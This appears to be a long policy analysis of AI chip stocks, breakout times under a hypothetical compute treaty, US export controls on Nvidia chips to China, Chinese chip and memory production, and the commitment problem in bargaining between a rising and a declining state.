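The notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* point out that chips typically last only a few years, so selling them adds less to a country's long-term capacity than selling the equipment to make them. Under a ban on new chips, the decay of each party's stock would lengthen its breakout time, and so make the ban safer, only if algorithms barely improved. If algorithmic progress stopped completely, a constant 9% annual loss would add 29 days to A's 289-day run in the first year, and after five years the run would take 463 days. Holding algorithms nearly still, however, is much harder to enforce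 than a ban on chip sales.

It also assumes that the chips fail at the expected rate. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large cluster needs about 5% spare capacity to keep jobs running 99.9% of the time, so a stock of spares wouldn't by itself look suspicious. If A stored 10,000 extra chips before signing, those spares could replace every chip that failed for about 13 months. Stored chips avoid the heat and electrical stress that wear out chips in use.

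A party can also slow the ageing of its chips by using them less. If wear is proportional to use and A ran its chips half as much, it would lose 4.5% a year instead of 9%, and its run after one year would take 101 days instead of 106. The size of this effect in modern AI chips is uncertain, but it favours a state that cares more about a future race than about present customers. The other state's chips would wear out serving paying users, which the agreement allows.

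Repairs make the stock last even longer, but "repair" is another term that is hard to define. Building one working server from the parts of two broken ones seems harmless. Fitting a new processor to an old circuit board is also a repair in the ordinary sense, but it adds a new chip to the stock. The party whose own companies make the chips would find both kinds of repair easier.

Hidden stocks are more serious because their relative value grows as the declared chips age. Suppose A hides 10,000 chips before signing and leaves them switched off. At first they equal a fifth of B's 50,000 declared chips. If B loses 9% of its chips each year, it has about 31,200 left after five years, and A's hidden chips equal almost a third of them. If B then learned of A's breakout and restarted its own project, it would have far fewer chips to use than when it signed.

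Chip failures also let A build a hidden stock after signing. Of A's 100,000 declared chips, about 9,000 would fail in the first year. If A falsely reported another 900 as broken and moved them elsewhere, the total would still look like ordinary wear. At 40% utilisation, 900 H100s would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about a month. Inspectors could prevent this by checking serial numbers and destroying every chip reported dead, but they would have to handle thousands a year.

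## United States controls on chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its frequent changes to the terms show how quickly one government can alter another's breakout time. For a government that breaks an agreement, the easiest source of chips is the data centres its own companies have already built. If export rules have kept those data centres small or weak for years, its training run takes longer and its rivals have more time to respond.

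Export controls leave a state with fewer chips, and the ones it can still buy are weaker. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American limits, and it performs only about 15% as many operations a second as an H100. A state cheating on an agreement would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100, and they would draw almost four times as much power, so a hidden site would be larger and easier to find. Higher prices matter mainly before the cheating starts. A government racing to build a forbidden system would pay almost anything for chips, but in ordinary years the companies that fill its data centres have limited budgets, which buy far less performance in H20s than in the chips Nvidia sells elsewhere.

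### How chips get through

Smuggling had supplied about a third of China's computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Chips sold under license can also reach unintended users. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*, citing the New York Times, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a company whose listed premises near Beijing stood empty. Corporate records link its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions, and two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front.

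Export rules also don't reach chips that buyers already hold. After the first controls, Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800, which passed data between chips more slowly than the H100 but was otherwise much the same. These sales stayed legal for about a year. In December 2024, more than a year after the United States stopped them, DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s. Any rule that gives buyers notice encourages them to stock up before it takes effect.

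Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips that they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, had advised that selling computing capacity was a service that the rules didn't cover, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra B300s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200, so Moonshot would have rented better chips than any it could legally import.

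Chips rented abroad are less useful to a country cheating on an AI agreement than chips at home. The data centre's owner can see how busy the chips are, though not always what they are computing, and can cut off a customer within minutes. But if the owner notices nothing until the training run has finished, the customer could already have copied the trained model home.

### The rules up to 2025

The rule of 7 October 2022 required licences for chips above set levels of speed and of data transfer between chips, which ended sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. BIS extended the controls to the H800 a year later, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). These limits relied mainly on total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. In December 2024 BIS added controls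 on advanced computing items and chip-making equipment, and in January 2025 it told chip factories and packaging companies to check their advanced-chip customers more carefully.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

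The terms for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China changed quickly in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for these sales, which stopped them. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

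### The H200 and the rule of November 2026

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the American government. The H200 has the raw speed of an H100 and more memory, so in about eight months Washington went from blocking the H20 to agreeing to allow sales of a chip more than six times as fast.

The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, BIS reviews licence applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American buyers, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. Buyers must screen their remote users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity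 American customers have received. The cap depends only on American purchases of the same product, and American companies were already buying newer chips.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million such chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records described in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the approved chips had reached a buyer by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

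By then Beijing was restricting the trade more than Washington was. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing admitted its first H200s in August under its own import licences, but that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At about $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the 600,000 as sales or one of the figures is wrong. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping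 these chips to China, but did not say why.

Two days earlier, BIS had released a rule on rented computing capacity, which took effect on 19 November. According to the BIS announcement, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule's terms. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres already giving such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that report their shipments, and it formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

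The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that 12 million TPP is the combined performance of about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 39 days, but would take more than a century to perform the 10^27 operations in the worked example. Sites that share a workload count as one, so a company that split a large run between several data centres would have to hide the connection for them to be counted separately.

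Congress may go further. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that in January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that in early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. None of the three was law when that article was published.

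### How much compute the controls deny

Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so every estimate of their effect is indirect. One estimate uses licence records. Sellers asked to export 3.4 million chips in six months, and BIS approved 879,000. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The requested chips would have made that total 2.7 times as large, and the approved chips would have added more than 40%. But sellers may have asked for more than they expected to sell, and Beijing kept out most of the approved chips. Chinese policy probably explains more of China's shortage of H200s during 2026 than American policy does.

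The new rule on rented capacity may matter more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five to six times the annual rate of Nvidia's licensed China sales in the quarter to October. The forecast is only a rough guide to the size of the rental route, because some of the affected chips would have served customers outside China and Nvidia expects to sell them to other buyers.

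*2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, cites two estimates of the wider gap in computing power between the United States and China. An analysis of product plans found that the chips produced by Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip designer, would have 4% of the total computing performance of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington closed the remaining gaps in its rules. Anthropic gives no range for either estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of where AI compute has ended up implies a ratio of about seven to one.

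Export controls explain only part of the gap between the two countries in these ratios. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) also cites spending. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies would probably own far fewer chips than American ones even if they could buy them freely.

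### What one sale does to the margin

In the worked example, state B can divert 50,000 H100-equivalents, half as many as state A. Suppose A's government lets its companies sell H200s to B just before the agreement freezes both states' chip stocks, and B later diverts all of them. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

| H200s sold to B | Comparable quantity in 2026 | B's training run | A's margin if B cheats |
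|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 579 days | 519 days |
| 10,000 | Received by each of several Chinese companies | 482 days | 422 days |
| 75,000 | BIS's approval for Alibaba | 231 days | 171 days |
| 600,000 | Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 45 days | −15 days |

A sale of 75,000 chips would also put B ahead of A, whose own run takes 289 days. If algorithms improved threefold over the following year, A's margin would fall to 17 days, compared with 133 if it had sold nothing. In practice, B could hardly divert every chip unnoticed. If it could divert only a tenth of the 600,000, A's margin would be 203 days, still less than half its margin before the sale.

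Tightening controls has the opposite effect. Suppose B rents 20,000 of its original 50,000 chips abroad and A's government cuts off access to them. B's run would then take 965 days instead of 579. A's margin would grow by more than a year, but if the agreement collapsed and both states raced, B would finish 676 days behind A instead of 290.

### What an agreement could rely on

A could make either change without breaking a treaty that limited only chip stocks and training runs. American law gives the Commerce Department broad power to allow or block chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington blocked exports of the H20, allowed them for a share of the revenue, licensed the H200 and then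 restricted rented chips. A Chinese government that accepted a cap in return for access to American chips would have good reason to doubt that the access would last as long as the cap.

The present terms may not last either. In November Trump suggested that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Beijing can also apply pressure. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and that China's suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

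The United States cannot rely on export controls. It cannot recall the chips that China already holds, and smugglers have kept finding ways to bring in more. If the Chinese government changed its mind about the chips in Hong Kong, they could reach the mainland within days, much faster than American officials could write a new rule.

If the controls were written into law, Chinese planners could rely more on them lasting, but a president could not easily offer to lift them in exchange for a Chinese cap. ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a post arguing that the AI Overwatch bill would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China. A treaty promise to supply chips would also need legal protection before Beijing could plan around it.

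### The dispute over controls

Supporters argue that controls preserve the American lead and that the lead makes a deal with China more likely. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and measures against copying American models could secure a 12 to 24 month lead by 2028, and that AI safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. It expects a close race to push companies to release models without enough testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. The Republican chairmen of two House committees took a similar view after a classified briefing in April 2026. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) credits export controls with strengthening America's advantage and lists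 smuggling and remote access among the ways China is trying to evade them.

The worked example gives this argument some support, because tighter controls lengthen B's breakout time and let A sign with less fear that B will cheat. But a lead also gives A less reason to sign, and neither Anthropic nor Plan A explains why a government that was ahead would accept limits on itself.

Critics answer that controls work for a while and then weaken the country that imposes them. Chan accepts that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but expects them to speed up the development of China's chip industry over the longer term and thinks they are unlikely to halt China's AI progress. Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly argued for selling the H200 because keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before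 the controls and that there is little evidence China will catch up soon.

Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls are useful in a negotiation only while China wants American chips and can't make enough of its own. Beijing refused most of the H200s in 2026, which suggests that it already values independence from American suppliers more than some of the compute they could provide. If China's own chips improve, an offer to relax the controls will be worth less to it each year, so Washington would get more in return by making the offer early.

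## Chinese chip production and the direction of the shift

Washington can't withhold chips that China makes itself, so if Chinese factories could fill China's data centres, American export licences would have little effect on China's breakout time, and waiting would favour Beijing. If the factories stay far behind, waiting favours Washington. To judge whether an agreement would weaken its position, each government has to estimate how many AI chips China can make and how fast that number will grow.

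### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, including the logic die, which does the arithmetic. Factories print many dies on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and then cut them out. Smaller transistors let a die do more arithmetic. In a September 2026 report by Venkat Somala on whether Huawei can catch Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's dies, fits about 224 million with the process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

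Yield is the share of dies that work. One defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail much more often than small ones. In Somala's example, a production line with a 70% yield on phone-sized dies (137 square millimetres) would have a 12% yield on 800-square-millimetre dies. By the same arithmetic, the yield would be about 18% for the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and about 35% for the smaller dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason, since they give it about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. The 70% is only an assumption, and according to American Affairs, SMIC's yields on its most advanced chips are often low and inconsistent.

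A logic die sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies that data from stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic die. Nvidia buys its HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and American rules forbid these companies to sell it to China. Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory on a shared silicon base through thousands of tiny wires. It is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry because Chinese companies have decades of experience assembling chips. Still, a single bad join can waste all the expensive parts in a package.

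Lithography machines draw circuits on a wafer by projecting a pattern of light onto it, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. The finest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Washington persuaded the Dutch government to keep those machines out of China, so Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can draw finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more dies.

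### Why memory limits output now

Somala estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of the 2026 chips will be a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, similar to the kind in phones. Another 430,000 will be 910Cs with foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and 80,000 will be 950s with smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 will contain HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American controls took effect, and Somala expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

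Even the 240,000 may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT was reportedly making trial batches of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but its listing prospectus mentioned no HBM project. Huawei sells chips with HBM of its own design but doesn't say who makes it.

Chan told Congress in April that the main near-term limit was the capacity to make advanced logic dies. He cited a report that SMIC and its partners wanted to raise advanced output from 20,000 wafers "per year" to 100,000 within one or two years. The 20,000 is probably a monthly figure, since the research firm SemiAnalysis had put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis called these estimates conservative and calculated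 that Huawei could get millions of dies a month from 20,000 wafers. Huawei's designs also suggest that memory is the tighter limit, because they put slow memory beside half of the logic dies, and a company short mainly of logic dies would have little reason to do that.

CXMT has the money to expand. Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, and CXMT earned $19.6 billion in nine months after losing $785 million in the same period of 2025. It expected to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware, and new factories could take it past 600,000. Most of those wafers become ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Somala uses, show CXMT's wafers for HBM increasing from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028.

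American equipment controls affect this expansion unevenly. They cover the machines that fill the vertical connections in a memory stack with metal and some of the machines that etch them, but not most of the machines that thin, align and bond the dies. CXMT has no EUV machines, so it needs more DUV exposures for each wafer. Lithography machines therefore limit its growth more than factory space does.

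### The supply of lithography machines

*Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026) reports that an American research centre counted about 343 of ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, in China by the start of 2026. About 270 were the NXT:1980i, which can help make the logic dies and HBM for Huawei's chips. Chinese companies imported about 180 of these in 2024 and 2025. The centre thinks the machines could support production at SMIC's present level for several years.

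Chinese replacements are far behind. In July 2026 Reuters identified Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, as the maker of China's first immersion DUV machines in series production. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Another Chinese model, from Yuliangsheng, is comparable to a machine that ASML introduced in 2008, Tom's Hardware reported. It depends on lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

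EUV is much harder. A Chinese prototype machine generates EUV light but hasn't made a working chip, according to TrendForce. In autumn 2026 the startup Langdao Silex exhibited a separate 15-watt light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company didn't switch it on at the exhibition and probably measured its power at the source, before losses on the way to the wafer. ASML's early production machines delivered 125 to 150 watts after some of those losses, and even that was too little for mass production.

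Langdao Silex expects to sell its light source in three to five years, but a complete machine also needs mirrors, a stage that moves the wafer precisely, and years of testing. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Somala expects nothing usable until after 2030. Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, had not heard of any mass production using a DUV machine that China announced several years earlier.

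Huawei is trying to get around the problem by stacking logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of SMIC's transistors take up no more area than one, so Huawei hopes to match the density of a far more advanced process by 2031. China can still import most of the bonding machines this needs. But Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI chips before 2030, because large, hot AI dies are much harder to stack than the phone chips it is practising on. Nvidia expects to sell its own stacked chips in 2028.

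### Chinese and American output

Somala converts these estimates into H100-equivalents. The Chinese HBM rows in the table leave out chips with slower memory, smuggled HBM and the old stockpile.

| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output | Nvidia's output | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 23 million | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 23 million | about 0.5% |
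| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled as Chinese HBM | 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | no estimate | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Huawei's total share falls from almost 4% to about 1% over two years because the foreign memory runs out, but its share from Chinese HBM alone doubles. Chinese production is therefore growing faster than Nvidia's, though from a tiny base, and this is not visible in total output. The 1% is a little low. If Huawei made another 750,000 chips with slow memory in 2028, its share would be about 1.4%.

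Although the uncertainty is large, the gap is much larger. Huawei's share in 2026 is only 6% at the top of Somala's range, and if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead through 2028. Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated Huawei's share at 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic cites the same percentages for 2026 and 2027, so its figures probably aren't independent support.

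McGuire assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which he described as double the highest public estimate. Somala now estimates the same number for that year. Analysts who expected about half as many were therefore badly wrong, and they could be wrong again. But much of the unexpected output depended on foreign parts that Huawei can't easily obtain again, including dies it got from TSMC through a shell company.

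Other Chinese companies make AI chips too. Chan cites market research that gave Chinese designers 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, with Huawei making up about half of that share, so counting all of them might roughly double Huawei's figures. The American total would also grow, because Nvidia's output doesn't include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI estimated that Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

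Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, which lowers utilisation and would lengthen China's breakout time beyond what a count of H100-equivalents suggests. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories are now helping to improve Huawei's software, so this delay may not last. Somala projects that Huawei's share measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running trained models, will rise from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

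Huawei is also trying to close the performance gap per chip. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that it moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027. That is three quarters early, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Huawei plans to release a new generation every year until 2029. Even so, Somala expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about seven times as fast as Huawei's to 17.5 times as fast in 2027.

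### Do controls speed up Chinese production?

In 2014 China set out to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Chan argues that this was a slow industrial policy until American controls turned it into a national emergency programme. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, blocked EUV sales and then restricted advanced chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese laboratories now have to work with Huawei, which gives the company the demanding customers it needs to improve its products.

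The market share figures are weaker evidence of growing Chinese production than they look, because the Chinese share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. Anthropic reports that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that imports of American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, but the executive's company wanted those chips.

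A US ban on finished chips probably speeds up Chinese designers, because it gives them customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. A ban on equipment or memory limits what Chinese factories can make. Washington has imposed both, so demand for Chinese chips is strong, but Chinese companies can't make enough of them. The H200 approvals loosened the ban on finished chips, while Beijing's limits on imports protected demand for Chinese ones.

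The strictest equipment controls have caused the longest delay. China has never had an ASML EUV machine and still has no working replacement. Controls on DUV machines were loose enough that China's share of ASML's immersion deliveries rose from 26% in 2022 to between 60% and 70% from early 2024 to early 2026, and China now has enough DUV machines for years. The comparison is imperfect because EUV machines are also far harder to copy. A study by the Center for a New American Security, which TrendForce reported in December 2025, treats the continuing trade in older DUV machines as a bigger risk than China's EUV prototype.

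The controls have probably delayed Chinese output and will probably keep delaying it until about 2030. It is much less certain whether they will have helped or hurt China's industry by 2035, because nobody can observe how much Beijing would have spent on EUV research if it could have bought the machines.

### Why a factory matters for longer than a shipment

The research centre that counted ASML's machines estimates that one NXT:1980i, with the right supporting equipment, could enable production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-class chips a year. Somala's totals imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, so one machine could add about 80,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is slightly more than the 75,000 H200s that Washington approved for Alibaba.

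After five years of 9% annual failures, about 47,000 of Alibaba's chips would still work. By then, the machine would have produced about 400,000 H100-equivalents, of which roughly 334,000 would still work, and it could make another 80,000 the next year. Its effect on the margin would still be growing, which is why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter about equipment than about chips.

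The estimate is a maximum, because the machine is useful only if the factory also has enough memory, packaging capacity, trained staff and spare parts. A bill that was moving through Congress in July would stop ASML from selling to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong or servicing their machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Cutting off service would slow those factories, though perhaps not at once, and would give China's own toolmakers more customers.

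Factories can also prepare for a breakout without violating an agreement. Somala calculates that HBM could grow from about 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026 to over 30% by 2030. If an agreement collapsed, a factory that had been making phone memory could switch to AI memory after some months of installing new equipment and training staff. Inspectors who count only AI chips in data centres would miss this potential capacity, and would struggle to argue that China should make less phone memory.

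### Which side is declining?

Based on the national shares of AI compute in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the American stock is about 7.2 times as large as China's. Each year this ratio is multiplied by the American growth factor divided by the Chinese one. If Nvidia's 2026 output were divided among countries in the same proportions, it would more than double the American stock, while Huawei's would increase China's by less than half. Including other companies' chips and some smuggling, a reasonable guess is that the American stock will grow by a factor of 2.4 in 2026 and the Chinese stock by a factor of 1.6.

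Those who expect the lead to widen assume that roughly these rates will continue, while those who expect it to narrow think Chinese production will soon grow much faster. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum Group, predicts that China will no longer depend on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and for the most advanced memory in 2028. It points out that Huawei's revenue from AI chips grew almost 14-fold in nine quarters, though foreign dies and memory made much of that possible. In the narrowing case, the table assumes growth of 1.8 times for the United States and 2.4 times for China. The two-phase case uses the widening rates until the end of 2028 and the narrowing rates after that.

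| US stock divided by China's | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead widens | 7.2 | 10.8 | 24 | 82 |
| Lead narrows | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Two phases | 7.2 | 10.8 | 24 | 10 |

In the two-phase case, China does not regain its 2025 position until early 2033, because it first has to recover what it loses before 2029.

The American lead in chips seems likely to start shrinking later than the end of 2028. The ratio of American to Chinese stocks keeps rising as long as the ratio of new chips is higher. Somala's fast-growth scenario has Huawei producing 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Nvidia doubled its output each year after 2028, it would make about 400 million that year, or 22 to 33 times as many. The American lead would stop growing at about that point but would barely shrink. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, the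 lead would shrink quickly, since the ratio of new chips would be between six and eight to one. Electricity shortages could cause such a slowdown in the United States, and Anthropic counts cheap and plentiful energy among China's strengths. A war could also close the factories in Taiwan and South Korea on which American output depends, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

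On this evidence, China is the declining party until about 2030, at least in compute, so its planners have most to fear from the next few years. The two-phase view still seems the best guide, with the turn coming later than the table assumes. The United States could become the declining party in the 2030s if China makes enough HBM and then gets either EUV or LogicFolding to work. Nobody can say with confidence when that would happen, but the 2030s are the decade American planners have most reason to fear.

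A freeze signed at the end of 2026 would suit China if it lasted only until 2029, because it would hold the American lead at about 11 to one instead of letting it grow to 24 to one. The United States would give up that gain and get little in return unless the limits still held when Chinese factories were ready. A longer agreement would benefit the United States more, but only if it also covered the factories. If it capped chips but not factories, CXMT could keep building during the freeze, while Nvidia's suppliers might cut their investment for lack of orders.

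A growing US lead in chips also doesn't guarantee a growing margin. In the widening case, China's stock still quadruples in three years, from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 8 million. Even without better algorithms, a Chinese training run of a given size would then take a quarter as long as before, so the United States would have less time to catch China cheating.

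## Why a declining party fears the future

China will probably fall further behind the United States in compute until about 2030, and the United States may lose ground after that. The country that expects to be stronger later could still offer its rival generous terms now and promise to keep them, and both would do better than if the agreement collapsed. But it could break that promise once its rival had become too weak to do much about it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they worked out its logic by studying why wars happen.

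### The puzzle of costly conflict

Both sides know beforehand that a war will be expensive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they don't agree to the outcome they expect from fighting and avoid the expense.

Suppose states A and B disagree over a prize worth 1. A has a 70% chance of winning a fight, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. Fighting is worth 0.6 to A (0.7 − 0.1) and 0.2 to B (0.3 − 0.1). These add up to 0.8, so a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, and any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both. Such deals exist whenever fighting causes losses. So neither A's expected gain from fighting nor the lack of a world government to stop A explains a war, because B could have offered A the same gain without one.

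Fearon thinks these deals fail mainly for two reasons. One is that sometimes each side has secrets and a motive to mislead the other. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians without giving away its plans. Similarly, a government competing in AI could prove that its breakout time is short by showing its best training methods, but then its rival would have them too.

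The commitment problem can arise even when each side knows what the other wants and how strong it is. Both can see a deal they would prefer to fighting, but at least one of them would have reason to break it later.

Fearon also considered disputes over something the parties cannot divide as an explanation for war, though he found it less convincing. An AI system that gave its owner permanent dominance might seem like an example. Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the parties could avoid fighting by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning. The loser could refuse to accept the result, however, so this is also a commitment problem.

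### When waiting is worse than fighting

Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year, and a fight would permanently decide who gets it. A's chance of winning a fight is p1 this year and p2 in every later year. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by c a year from the time it starts. The discount factor, d, measures how much the parties care about the future. If d is 0.9, next year's prize is worth 90% as much as this year's, and all the prizes together are worth 1 ÷ (1 − d), or 10.

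If A fights now, it can expect (p1 − c) ÷ (1 − d). If it keeps the peace, the most B can give it this year is the whole prize. Next year B will be stronger, and it will offer A only just enough to make fighting pointless, which is p2 − c a year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p2 − c) ÷ (1 − d). A prefers conflict when fighting now is worth more than that, which simplifies to:

d(p1 − p2) > (1 − d)(1 − p1 + c)

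The left side is what A loses by growing weaker, discounted because the loss starts next year. The right side is the most B can do this year to make up for it, which is the whole prize minus what A would get from fighting.

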